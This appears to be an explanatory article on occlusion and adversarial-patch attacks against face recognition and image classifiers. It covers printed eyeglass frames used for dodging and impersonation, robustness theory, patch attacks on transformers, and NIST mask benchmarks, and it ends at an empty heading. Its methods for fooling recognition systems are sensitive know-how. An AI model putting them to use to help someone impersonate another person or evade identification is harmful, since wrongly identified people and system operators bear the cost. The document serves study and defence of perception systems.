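# Occlusion attacks on face recognition and the safety of machine-learning perception

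## What an occlusion attack is and how face recognition works

An occlusion attack covers part of a scene or image with something chosen to make a machine-learning system err. In the best-known case, described in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face recognition models fail to recognise the wearer or mistake the wearer for a specific other person. When one man wore such frames, a model identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich about 88 per cent of the time.

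### From photograph to score

A face recognition system turns a photograph into a list of numbers and compares that list with others on file. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides the algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. An object on the face can interfere at any of these stages.

The detector finds the face in the picture. If it finds none, the system never tries to identify the person, and she escapes recognition. Viola–Jones, for years the most popular detector, works poorly on covered faces, and the National Academies now call it outdated.

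The software then aligns the face by rotating, centring and cropping it, usually with the two eyes as reference points, and shrinks the result to a small square. A phone photograph may measure 3,000 by 4,000 pixels, but the square is typically between 112 and 256 pixels on a side. Pores, single hairs and any fine detail on a pair of glasses disappear at that size, so an attacker's pattern has to be coarse enough to survive the shrinking.

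A neural network then converts the square into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. (The National Academies call it a template.) The first layer weights, averages and combines pixel values, whether the pixels show skin or a spectacle frame. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, and the last layer outputs the embedding. Developers train the network on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, with varied poses, lighting and degrees of concealment, until pictures of the same person yield similar embeddings and pictures of different people yield dissimilar ones. FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, which appear often in the research literature, differ mainly in the training objective used to make embeddings similar or dissimilar.

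The comparator takes two embeddings and returns a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. No two photographs of a face are identical, so the system can't require an exact match as it would for a password. Instead, the operator chooses a threshold, the score above which the system accepts a match. Some systems add presentation attack detection, which checks that a genuine, undisguised face is in front of the camera and not a mask, photograph or other artefact. According to the National Academies, mechanisms for catching disguise and impersonation do not always work and can introduce errors.

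The whole process is very accurate under good conditions. According to the National Academies, the leading algorithms of 2023 return the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people. That figure comes from standardised photographs of people who cooperated with the photographer. Accuracy falls sharply without those conditions, and an attacker is not cooperating even if she stands still and looks straight into the lens.

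### Verification, identification and closed sets

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes two tasks. Verification compares a new image with one known face, as when a phone checks that its user is its owner. Identification searches a database for anyone who matches, as when police try to find a suspect's name. At American airports, the Transportation Security Administration runs one-to-one verification checks, while a separate government service performs identification by matching travellers' live photographs against a stored set.

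Sharif and colleagues attacked closed-set classifiers, which are trained to choose among a fixed list of names. One model's list had 2,622 celebrities, another's had 143 people, and the smallest had ten. Such a classifier assigns a probability to each name and picks the highest, optionally only if it exceeds a cut-off. Without a cut-off, it always gives a stranger somebody's name. Adding a person to the list requires further training, whereas the operator of an embedding model only has to store the list of numbers for that person's face. An embedding model can also report that a face matches nobody enrolled.

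What counts as a successful attack depends on the type of system. The wearer evades a closed-set classifier if any other name scores higher than hers. To evade an embedding model, she has to push her own match score below a threshold, so an attack that works on a classifier doesn't show that it would also work on an embedding model. The requirements for impersonation differ too. In a ten-name classifier, the target's name has to outscore the other nine. At a gate that uses an embedding model, the attacker's match score with the target has to clear a fixed threshold, however low the other scores are.

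### What moving the threshold does

In an invented example, ten employees each try an office door once and score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.77, 0.72, 0.64 and 0.55 against their own records. Ten strangers each try it once against an employee's record. They are called zero-effort impostors because they make no attempt to deceive the system. Their two highest scores are 0.67 and 0.58, and the other eight are below 0.50. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects.

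| Threshold | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 strangers (20%) | 0 of 10 employees (0%) |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 strangers (10%) | 1 of 10 employees (10%) |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 strangers (0%) | 2 of 10 employees (20%) |

No threshold brings both rates to zero, because one stranger scored higher than two employees. Real systems make far fewer errors than this door does, but they have the same trade-off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition algorithms since 2000. Neither rate means much without the threshold at which it was measured, and NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) includes the threshold T in its notation for both, FMR(T) and FNMR(T).

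Suppose one of the strangers puts on patterned glasses that raise his score against the manager's record from 0.40 to 0.65. He gets in at the two lower thresholds but not at 0.70. An employee who would prefer a camera not to recognise her needs a lower score instead. Her usual score of 0.85 must drop by 0.35 to reach the lowest threshold, but by only 0.15 to reach the highest. Raising the threshold therefore makes it harder to pass as someone else and easier to go unrecognised.

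The door's owner could not have foreseen either of them from the table, because every rate in it came from people who weren't trying to deceive the system. Sharif and colleagues observed that developers had traditionally evaluated face detection and recognition on the assumption that people would not try to fool them.

Searching a larger database produces more false matches. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a search through a million records returns ten wrong people on average. NIST (2021) therefore treats the false positive rate of a search as a function of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled. It also separates identification, where the threshold is above zero, from investigation, where the threshold is zero and someone examines a list of the best candidates whatever their scores. In an investigation, a person with a low score is left off the list only if enough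 other people in the database resemble the picture more than she does.

### Structured nuisances, noise and minimal perturbations

Occlusion is one of many changes to an image that a classifier ought to ignore. *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016) defines nuisance as variability that has no effect on the result of the task, and gives changes of lighting, occlusion and geometric distortion as examples. Alhussein Fawzi's doctoral thesis of the same year uses the phrase "structured nuisances", and his 2019 talk, *Robustness and geometry of deep neural networks*, puts the eyeglass study under that heading. A structured nuisance, then, is a change with a recognisable form (occlusion, rotation, lighting) that alters the image but not the correct answer.

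Fawzi compares occlusion with two other kinds of change. Random noise shifts the pixels in an arbitrary direction and requires no knowledge of the model. A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to the pixels that changes the model's answer, and computing it requires full knowledge of the model. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) reports that for two standard image classifiers, the average minimal perturbation was 100 times smaller than the typical magnitude of an image, too faint for a person to notice. Random noise may have to be several orders of magnitude stronger than that to cause an error. Unlike either of these, an occluder leaves most of the picture unchanged but can change the covered part by any amount.

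The categories overlap, which causes some confusion in the literature. "Structured" describes the form of a change, while "adversarial" describes how someone chose it. A printed eyeglass frame is both because it has the shape of an everyday object and colours computed to cause errors in a particular model.

The clause about the correct answer needs more care when the occlusion is large. A bag over the head does not change who the person is, but no observer could identify them from the picture, so the best a system can do is decline to answer. Fawzi and Frossard account for this by giving large occlusions a low probability in their measurements. Engineers also have to set a limit on occlusion size, and that limit affects what counts as an error.

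### Accident, carelessness and design

Covering part of the face is an occlusion attack when someone does it to make face recognition fail. A scarf can blow across a chin by accident, and a traveller can carelessly leave her sunglasses on at the gate. Choosing those sunglasses because the gate fails on them is an attack, even though the camera may record the same picture.

Deliberate occlusion differs from ordinary occlusion in how often the image that causes an error turns up. Anyone with enough footage can estimate how often scarves and sunglasses appear and how many errors they cause. An attacker looks for the worst case and can keep using it once she finds it, so an error that would be too rare to matter among ordinary passers-by can happen every time she walks up to the camera.

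An occluder with no pattern can fool a face classifier if it is placed in the right position. Fawzi and Frossard placed three plain black rectangles on photographs of celebrities and used an algorithm to search for positions that confused VGG-Face, a closed-set face classifier, while favouring small rectangles over large ones. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn. In many cases, a fairly small rectangle over the nose changed the classifier's answer. For faces, they published example pictures but no error rate, so the experiment shows that such positions exist but not how common they are.

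### What attackers want, and what they can reach

Dodging means making the system fail to recognise the attacker as herself, while impersonation means making it recognise her as one particular other person. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to be easier, since any wrong answer counts as success.

The attacker's access matters as much as her aim. A digital attack edits the pixels of an image directly, so the attacker must be able to alter the image before it reaches the model. That is plausible where a website accepts a photograph from the user's own device, but much less so at a gate with a built-in camera. A physical attack uses a real object or light that a camera then records. According to *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition, a physical pattern must withstand lens distortion, sensor noise, colour correction and compression,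 as well as changes of angle, distance and light. The wearer cannot adjust the pattern once she is in front of the camera. Early patches that were not designed for these conditions lost much of their effect after realistic capture, so success on stored image files is weak evidence that a patch will work when someone wears it in front of a camera.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, whereas a black-box attacker sees at most the system's outputs. Sharif and colleagues worked mainly in the white-box setting, with a smaller black-box experiment on a commercial system. White-box results are best treated as close to the worst case for the model tested. Secrecy gives a deployed system some protection, though perhaps not much. The National Academies describe ArcFace as the "go to" approach in face recognition and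 say a well-maintained code repository on GitHub helped make it so. An attacker can develop an attack on a published model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works against another model. Wei and colleagues still consider transfer to unknown commercial systems one of the central difficulties.

The most worrying combination depends on where the system is used. On a phone, it is physical impersonation, because a stranger who passes as the owner can access everything on the device, whereas an owner whom the phone rejects can use a passcode. The attacker can also work in private, so they don't need to look normal. At an access gate, impersonation is also the main concern, but guards or other people may be watching, so the attack must not make them suspicious. Sharif and colleagues chose glasses partly for that reason.

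Watchlists reverse the incentives. Cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, and a person on the list gains by dodging. Nobody notices when she succeeds, because a missed match produces no alarm. Impersonation can also be useful here. Sharif and colleagues imagine an attacker who confuses the police by making surveillance systems in distant places "detect" the same person at once.

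Attacks on road-sign reading have goals similar to those of attacks on face recognition, although no identities are involved. An attacker can try to prevent a sign from being read or cause it to be read as a different sign. She does not need to be there when the car arrives, because the sign stands where anyone can reach it. Snow, dirt and branches can also cover signs, so accidental occlusion is a large part of the problem.

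Some people dodge face recognition for legitimate reasons. Sharif and colleagues mention shoppers who object to its use by merchants, and earlier designers had tried make-up, hairstyles and glasses that emit near-infrared light. Wei and colleagues classify the 2016 eyeglass frames as a privacy technique, but their standard for success is stricter than the one in the original experiments because they require that a protected face match nobody. Dodging a closed-set classifier causes the wearer to be identified as someone else, which may suit a fugitive but is a poor result for someone who only wanted privacy and for the person wrongly identified.

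### The evidence, and the argument it has to serve

No single study can tell a buyer of gates or a regulator of cars everything they need to know. Theory can establish whether covering a small area could change a model's answer, and under what assumptions. Benchmark measurements show how often ordinary masks, sunglasses and obstructions cause errors. Laboratory attacks show what a determined person achieved against a particular model in a particular room. Experiments on defences test whether a protection works, and the informative ones use an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Product tests cover the complete system, including its threshold and disguise checks, but the testers can seldom look inside. Incident reports describe harm in actual use but leave out failures that nobody noticed.

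A safety case uses these findings as evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument refers to the system's operating conditions, which are the stated circumstances in which its makers intend it to work, including the lighting, the distance and what may cover the face. If the makers of a gate specify uncovered faces, the error rates they measured do not apply to a man in sunglasses. The safety case still needs evidence of what happens if he walks up to the gate.

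## Theory: why changing a small area can change the result

### Average robustness

A classifier can cope well with typical occlusions and still fail badly on the worst one. Fawzi and Frossard measure how it copes with typical ones by a quantity they call average robustness. It needs a set of possible nuisances, such as every rectangle that could cover part of a photograph, and a prior, which states how probable each of them is. When a nuisance θ alters a photograph x, the classifier still assigns some probability to the correct label. The robustness at x is the average of that probability over nuisances drawn from the prior:

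μ(x) = E[ p(correct label | x, θ) ]

Averaging μ(x) over photographs gives a score ρ between 0 and 1 for the whole classifier. In an invented example, nine stickers in ten land on a cheek and leave the classifier 98 per cent confident in the right name. The tenth lands over an eye and reduces that confidence to 20 per cent. The average robustness is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.20, or about 0.90.

Nobody can try every rectangle on every photograph, so Fawzi and Frossard estimate ρ by sampling. They take M photographs, apply N random nuisances to each and average the NM results. If the prior is the same for every photograph, their theorem puts the estimate within t of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

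NM ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, t and δ are both 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.689, the denominator is 0.005 and the quotient is 737.8, so 738 samples are enough. Halving the permitted error to 0.025 raises the number to 2,952. The number does not depend on how many ways an occlusion can vary, so three rectangles of any shape need no more samples than one square of fixed size.

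The bound rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent results is likely to be from its expected value. Fawzi and Frossard treat all NM results as independent in their proof, which is a mistake when several results share a photograph, because a blurred photograph tends to do badly under every occlusion. Under their formula, a tester could apply 738 occlusions to a single photograph and call the result an average over all photographs. Using 738 different photographs with one occlusion each is safe, and also meets the stricter condition M ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²), which they prove for priors that vary from one photograph to another.

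### Why a good average leaves room for an attack

An attacker can choose where to put the sticker. If she puts it over her eye, the classifier's confidence in her name is 20 per cent every time, although its average robustness is still 0.90. A benchmark mean estimates the average of p(correct label | x, θ) over θ, while the attacker looks for the θ that minimises that probability. We can infer little about the minimum from even a precise estimate of the average. If one occlusion in a thousand fools a classifier, a random sample of 738 occlusions has a 48 per cent chance of including none that fool it.

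Taking more samples doesn't help if the prior leaves out the attack. The eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues occupied about 6.5 per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, or some 3,260 pixels with three colour values each. A benchmark of ordinary spectacles would include black, brown and tortoiseshell frames, but almost certainly not a pattern computed against one particular network.

Fawzi and Frossard therefore added a search for nuisances that cause errors, using the Metropolis algorithm, a standard method of random sampling. Each nuisance's weight is its prior probability multiplied by the total probability that the classifier gives to the wrong labels. The search starts from a random nuisance and repeatedly proposes small random changes. It accepts any change that raises the weight. It accepts a change that lowers the weight with a probability equal to the new weight divided by the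 old one, so it accepts a drop from 0.10 to 0.02 one time in five. Accepting some drops helps the search move on from the first high-weight nuisance it finds. Over many steps, the search spends most of its time among nuisances that are fairly probable and for which the classifier gives wrong labels a high probability. The method uses only the classifier's output probabilities, so a black-box attacker who can see them could also use it.

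On handwritten digits, their most robust network scored an average of 0.96 under mild stretching, rotation and shifting, and 0.90 under moderate distortions. The search still found fairly small distortions that turned a 2 into a 7, an 8 or a 3. Test accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, cut one network's test error from 1.26 to 0.88 per cent but left its robustness to mild distortions at 0.90.

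The same search found the black rectangles that fooled VGG-Face. It moved their corners for 1,000 steps. Besides the Daniel Craig example, it produced rectangles that made the classifier label Aamir Khan as Craig Robinson. Fawzi and Frossard chose their published pictures only from samples that had changed the label, so the pictures don't show an error rate. An attacker who also chooses the colours has far more possible patterns to try.

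A simpler example, from the 2017 review by Fawzi and colleagues, shows how a classifier that makes no errors can still be easy to fool. The task is to tell vertical stripes from horizontal ones. Every vertical picture is also slightly brighter and every horizontal one slightly darker, by an amount too small for a person to see. A linear classifier can get every picture right using brightness alone, but slightly brightening a horizontal picture then changes its answer. The review suggests that deep networks may rely on similar proxies.

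### What it costs to reach only part of the picture

A picture with d pixel values is a point in a d-dimensional space, which a classifier divides into regions, one for each label. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the shortest step from the picture into another region. An attacker who can alter only some of the pixels can move the picture in only some directions, so she usually needs a longer step to change the label.

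In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard calculated how much longer an attacker's step must be when she can use only some of the d independent directions. They assume that she is limited to a random subspace, meaning a set of m independent directions and all their combinations, and picks the best step inside it. They call this semi-random noise. Her shortest step is about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. With one hundredth of the directions, she needs a step about ten times as long, which may still be too faint to notice in a complex picture.

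The formula is easiest to derive for a linear classifier with two labels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks the label by the sign of the total:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w is the vector of weights, and ‖w‖ is its length. A step r changes the total by w·r, so a step of a given length has the most effect when it runs along w. The shortest step that brings the total f(x) to zero therefore has length |f(x)|/‖w‖. If the attacker can move only within a subspace S, her best direction is along P_S w, the part of w inside S. She then needs a step of length |f(x)|/‖P_S w‖, which is longer by a factor of ‖w‖/‖P_S w‖.

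By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of w is the sum of its squared components along any d perpendicular directions. If the directions are chosen at random, all orientations are equally likely, so each component contributes 1/d of the total on average and m of them contribute m/d. ‖P_S w‖² is therefore about (m/d)‖w‖², and the factor is about √(d/m). The appendix to *Robustness of classifiers* limits how far the factor is likely to vary by chance. When m is at least 250, the squared factor lies between 0.8 and 1.3 times d/m with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

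With a single random direction, m is 1 and the factor is √d, or nearly 400 for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise therefore has to be much stronger than a computed perturbation to cause an error.

Neural networks aren't linear, but Fawzi and colleagues show that a similar result holds if the boundary near the picture is flat enough. They checked this on four networks, two small ones and two trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of 1,000 random pictures per network, they drew a random subspace and compared the step restricted to it with the unrestricted step. The ratio of the restricted step to the unrestricted one, divided by √(d/m), averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for every network and for values of m from a quarter to a hundredth of d. Individual pictures varied more. When m was a hundredth of d, the standard deviation was 0.34 for a small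 network that classifies digits but no more than 0.08 for the ImageNet networks.

### The eyeglass frame

For a frame that covers 6.5 per cent of the pixels, m/d is 0.065 and √(1/0.065) is about 3.9. An attacker who can colour only the frame would therefore need a change about 3.9 times as large, in total length, as one who can alter the whole picture. In the network check, subspaces of dimension d/16, close to the frame's share, gave average ratios within 2 per cent of the formula. This makes it less surprising that frames worked on Sharif and colleagues' networks, but the figure of 3.9 is only a rough guide.

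The main problem with the formula is that it assumes a random subspace, whereas a frame is a fixed region. For a linear classifier, the factor depends on the share of w's squared length that falls on the frame's pixels. If the classifier gives extra weight to the area around the eyes and 25 per cent falls on the frame, the factor drops to 2. If only 1 per cent does, it rises to 10. The pattern must also be coarse enough to survive shrinking, which leaves the attacker fewer free choices. If she can vary the colours only in blocks of four by four pixels, m falls to a sixteenth and the formula gives about 16 instead of 3.9.

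That larger figure may be too pessimistic for her, since some subspaces are more useful than random ones. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) notes that attackers have succeeded within fixed subspaces, including smooth, coarse patterns known as low frequencies, and offers a theory of why. Fawzi and colleagues also tried a structured subspace, allowing only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, with d about 228 times m. A faint overlay of these words made a network label a potflower as a pineapple, although the altered picture looked the same as the original. This example is a single picture, and they acknowledge that it departs from their theory.

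Pixel values are also bounded, and the factor of 3.9 doesn't account for this because it applies to the total length of the step, not to the change in any one pixel. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who may change each pixel value by at most ε. Against a linear classifier, such an attacker changes every value by ε and shifts the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the attacker can change only m randomly chosen values out of d, their absolute weights add up to about m/d of that sum, so ε has to be d/m times as large for the same shift. For the frame, this factor is about 15.4. An attack that needs a change of 2 levels out of 255 across the whole picture would need about 31 on the frame. One that needs 20 levels would need about 308, which is more than the maximum possible change of 255.

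Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, with 10,000 pictures and random subsets of the pixel values. Their curves of success against ε nearly coincided once they rescaled ε by m/d. Success dropped significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the values. The eyeglass frame covers 6.5 per cent, so an attacker limited to a random subset of that size would succeed less often. Godfrey and colleagues note that a well-chosen subspace can probably do better than a random one.

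The third assumption is that the boundary is flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. Their theorem requires this ball's radius to be at least about 5d/m times the shortest unrestricted step, or about 77 times for the frame. If the boundary meets this condition, they guarantee only that the result lies between roughly 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), or 3.4 to 5.7 for the frame. The cross-sections they plotted in random directions looked flat, but according to the 2017 review by Fawzi and colleagues, boundaries can curve sharply along a few directions. Where the boundary bends towards the picture, a shorter step is enough. None of this work measured the curvature in the directions available when only the spectacle frame can change.

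### Receptive fields

The geometric explanation describes the classifier's decision boundary but not its internal workings. Later work on adversarial patches, which are small areas that an attacker can fill with any pattern, studies how a patch's effect spreads inside the network.

In a convolutional network, each number in a later layer depends on a region of the picture called its receptive field. *PatchGuard* (2020) gives the receptive field of ResNet-50's final local features as 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the 224-by-224 picture. A patch in one corner therefore lies within the receptive field of most features, although its influence is weak far from the field's centre. In tests, a patch covering 3 per cent of the picture corrupted an additional 24.5 per cent of the local predictions on ImageNet and 40 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures.

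According to *DetectorGuard* (2021), a patch can reach at most (p + r − 1)/s features along each side, rounded up, where p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the receptive field and s is the spacing between features, all in pixels. In a network with 17-pixel receptive fields spaced 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch can reach at most 6 features along each side, or 36 of the 784 in a 224-pixel picture. For ResNet-50, whose features are 32 pixels apart, the formula gives 17 along each side, but the picture has only 7, so the patch can reach them all.

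The result also depends on how the network combines its features. *PatchGuard* found that patches tend to create extremely large evidence for the wrong label. Suppose 40 local features each contribute 1 point to the right label and 9 corrupted ones each contribute 10 to a wrong label. The wrong label wins by 90 to 40, although more than four fifths of the features are correct. Many certified defences use small receptive fields and limit how much any one feature can contribute.

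### Attention

Vision transformers spread information differently, by letting every part of the picture draw on every other part. They cut the picture into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers called a token. From each token, the network computes three more lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then scores a token's query against the key of every token by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the products. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the weights determine how much of each value the token takes in.

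Softmax exaggerates differences between attention scores. With 196 tokens and equal scores, each token gets about 0.5 per cent of the attention. If one score is 10 higher than the rest, that token gets 99 per cent. If a patch produces a key that matches every query, all the tokens take almost all their information from the patch.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) found in *Give Me Your Attention* that, in a simplified model, the attack needed a smaller change when the weights that produce queries and keys were large, when the lists were long and when the inputs were not centred on zero. Off-centre inputs make the queries cluster in one place and the keys in another, so the attacker only has to move one key to the queries. Trained transformers seem to meet these conditions. By one measure of size, the query and key weights in the first layer grew from 0.80 before training to 61 in one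 transformer and 175 in another.

Lovisotto and colleagues also found that ordinary attacks largely miss this weakness. These attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, and the part of the gradient that runs through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth the size of the part that runs through the values. They therefore optimised the patch to attract attention directly. Patches covering 0.5 per cent of the picture cut some transformers' accuracy on ImageNet to as low as zero. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks do, since an attack designed for another kind of network is a weak test of a transformer.

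*Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) also attributes the vulnerability to attention, and reports that smoothing the attention weights improved robustness and rarely reduced accuracy on clean pictures. A computed patch still worked when the experimenters moved it to line up exactly with another of the transformer's squares, but not when they shifted it a single pixel out of line. This matters for physical attacks because no one can keep glasses positioned that precisely. However, an attacker can allow for movement when computing the pattern, so other patches may be less fragile.

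Published advice for designers conflicts. The 2020 defence *PatchGuard* recommends small receptive fields as protection. An unrelated 2025 paper on anomaly detection, also called *PatchGuard*, argues that attention concentrated on a few tokens makes a transformer easier to attack, and compares such attention to small receptive fields. The papers most likely disagree because they address different attacks. A small receptive field keeps the damage from a patch in one place, while broad attention can average out small changes scattered over the whole picture.

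### Cameras, printers and complete systems

These results all apply to digital images, but printing and photographing a pattern changes its pixel values. Sharif and colleagues fooled a network digitally by altering the whole face by an average of only 1.7 levels per pixel, apparently on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error was 22.9 levels, more than 13 times as large. Multiplying 1.7 by the frame's factor of 15.4 gives about 26 levels, roughly the size of the printing error. This estimate is crude, because 1.7 was the change their method happened to produce and not the smallest possible, but it suggests why a physical attacker does better with strong colours on a small area than with a faint change everywhere. The formulas don't account for printing error or for colours a printer can't reproduce. They also assume that the pattern stays on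 the same pixels, but a wearer turns her head and the software then rotates, crops and shrinks the picture.

For a deployed system, the largest unknown is the length of the shortest unrestricted step, which depends on the model and the photograph. Multiplying that length by √(d/m) gives the actual amount of change. The manufacturer can estimate the length from the model's parameters, but the buyer of a gate usually can't.

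The label boundaries in these studies also belong to classifiers with a fixed list of answers. An embedding model has a boundary too, which consists of all the pictures that score exactly the threshold against a given record. This boundary moves whenever the operator changes the threshold. The same geometry should apply if the boundary is flat enough, but the four networks that Fawzi and colleagues checked classified digits and everyday objects, and none compared faces. Their calculation also leaves out face detection and presentation attack detection, either of which could stop the wearer before the system compares faces.

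## Benchmark measurements with ordinary masks, sunglasses and obstructions

After people around the world began wearing face masks in 2020, NIST measured how ordinary masks affect face recognition when nobody is attacking the system.

### How NIST tested masks

In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested 89 verification algorithms that developers had submitted before the pandemic. Their November follow-up, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, added 65 newer algorithms and brought the total to 152.

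The test simulates a border check in which the system compares a masked traveller's face with an earlier visa or passport photograph. The reference pictures were 1,019,232 well-lit portraits against a white background, taken from applications for immigration benefits. The comparison pictures were 5,225,633 webcam shots of travellers entering the United States. Border staff took these in a hurry, so heads were tilted, some faces were underexposed and the eyes were on average only 38 pixels apart.

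NIST used software to add masks to photographs of travellers, rather than photographing people in real masks. The software located points on each face and drew a plain mask over it, which let the experimenters change one thing at a time. They varied the mask's colour, shape (round, or wide enough to span the whole face) and height, with the upper edge below the nose, at the usual level or near the eyes. The largest mask hid about 70 per cent of the face.

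For each algorithm, Ngan and colleagues found the threshold at which one in 100,000 comparisons between different unmasked people produced a match. They kept that threshold for the masked pictures because most systems use a fixed threshold whatever people are wearing. The November study made about 3.2 million comparisons between pictures of the same person and 200 million between pictures of different people. At a rate of one in 100,000, the comparisons between different people yield about 2,000 false matches, enough to measure a change in the rate fairly precisely.

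### How often masked people were rejected

The July results varied enormously between algorithms. The table gives false non-match rates for three of them with wide masks.

| Developer of the algorithm | No mask | Blue, below nose | Blue, usual height | Blue, near eyes | Black, usual height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.39% | 0.77% | 2.37% | 4.55% | 2.54% |
| Neurotechnology | 1.00% | 7.94% | 34.50% | 44.60% | 48.93% |
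| Idemia | 1.11% | 20.51% | 64.69% | 69.68% | 74.02% |

All three algorithms were accurate on bare faces, as the first column shows, but this was a poor guide to their accuracy on masked ones. With an ordinary blue mask, Deepglint's algorithm rejected one traveller in 42, while Idemia's rejected nearly two in three. For the median algorithm, a mask at the usual height multiplied the false non-match rate by about 25.

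Developers adapted within months. In November, Ngan and colleagues found that the median false non-match rate on masked faces was about 25 per cent lower for newer algorithms than for older ones, and some developers had cut their rates up to tenfold. In the best cases, the rate rose from 0.3–0.5 per cent without a mask to 2.4–5 per cent with one. The masked rate was about as good as the best algorithms had achieved on bare faces in mid-2017. Other newer algorithms that did well on bare faces still rejected 10 to 40 per cent of masked ones.

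At a door, a false rejection often does little harm because the person can try again. If each attempt failed independently 5 per cent of the time, only one person in 400 would fail twice. Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help someone wearing a mask. Someone who squinted the first time can open her eyes, but if the algorithm performs poorly on faces with her kind of mask, it will probably reject her again.

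These figures are now out of date. Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects* summarises NIST's continuing evaluation as of December 2023, after 263 submissions. The best false non-match rate was 0.60 per cent with masks and 0.13 per cent without. Neurotechnology's own algorithm scored 0.75 and 0.21 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent for its 2020 entry. The company sells face recognition and had an interest in publicising its third place. The summary gives a false match rate of 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million. If that rate is right, the 2023 figures come from a stricter threshold than those of 2020, and the improvement is larger than the error rates alone suggest.

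Neurotechnology's error rate was still about 3.6 times as high with masks. NIST has continued to test algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers a March 2026 update that ranks algorithms on mugshots and on visa, border and kiosk pictures.

### Whether strangers get in more easily

A mask on the traveller alone does not help her pass as someone else. In most cases, false match rates fell slightly when the new picture had a mask and the stored one did not, usually by less than a factor of two. Part of that fall may come from NIST's scoring, which counts a comparison as a low score if the algorithm fails to produce an embedding, perhaps because it finds no face. An algorithm that refused every masked face would therefore have a false match rate of zero, even though it could not match any masked traveller to her own stored picture.

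When both pictures showed masked faces, however, the false match rate for most algorithms was 10 to 100 times as high at the same threshold. A system set to accept one stranger in 100,000 would accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. This could happen at an airport that photographs masked passengers at check-in and compares them with those photographs at the gate. According to Lab Manager, a stranger would also be far more likely to unlock a phone whose stored picture showed a masked face.

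Many algorithms also rejected fewer genuine travellers when both pictures had masks. Higher similarity scores for both matching and non-matching pairs would explain both effects. The most likely reason is that the algorithms treat the mask as part of the face, so two strangers score as more similar when both wear blue masks.

Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate for every combination of masked and bare faces. Idemia's earlier algorithm in the table rejected nearly two thirds of masked travellers, so one developer's products can differ greatly. Ngan and colleagues suggest that a system might keep the false match rate stable by, for example, storing two embeddings for a bare face, one from the whole face and one from the area around the eyes, and comparing only the eye areas when it detects a mask.

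### Sunglasses and real masks

Neither of the 2020 studies measured the effect of sunglasses. Some travellers in the pictures wore glasses, but NIST neither collected pictures to study this nor drew glasses onto faces. The mask results are a poor substitute because a system that compares only the area around the eyes when it detects a mask would have very little left to compare if the traveller also wore dark lenses. Sunglasses can also disturb the alignment step, which usually relies on the eyes. Progress on masks since 2020 may therefore not have improved recognition of people in sunglasses, and a buyer who expects people to wear them needs separate measurements.

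At an attended gate, staff have a simpler remedy: they can notice the sunglasses and ask the traveller to remove them. Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing* explains that NIST now tests software that looks for faults in face pictures, such as closed eyes or blur, separately from recognition. A watchlist operator using a street camera can't ask passers-by to take off their sunglasses, and so needs to know how often sunglasses cause missed matches.

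Real masks may also differ from drawn ones. They slip, crease and fit some faces badly. A camera that adjusts its exposure automatically may overexpose the skin around the eyes when the mask is dark, or underexpose it when the mask is white. NIST drew its masks on finished photographs, so its results leave out these effects. Ngan and colleagues therefore advise system owners to test their algorithm on their own pictures of people in real masks.

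The studies also tested only one-to-one verification, with people who were mostly looking at the camera. They give a rough idea of how masks would affect a search of a large database, but they do not give an error rate for such a search.

### When the occluder adds something of its own

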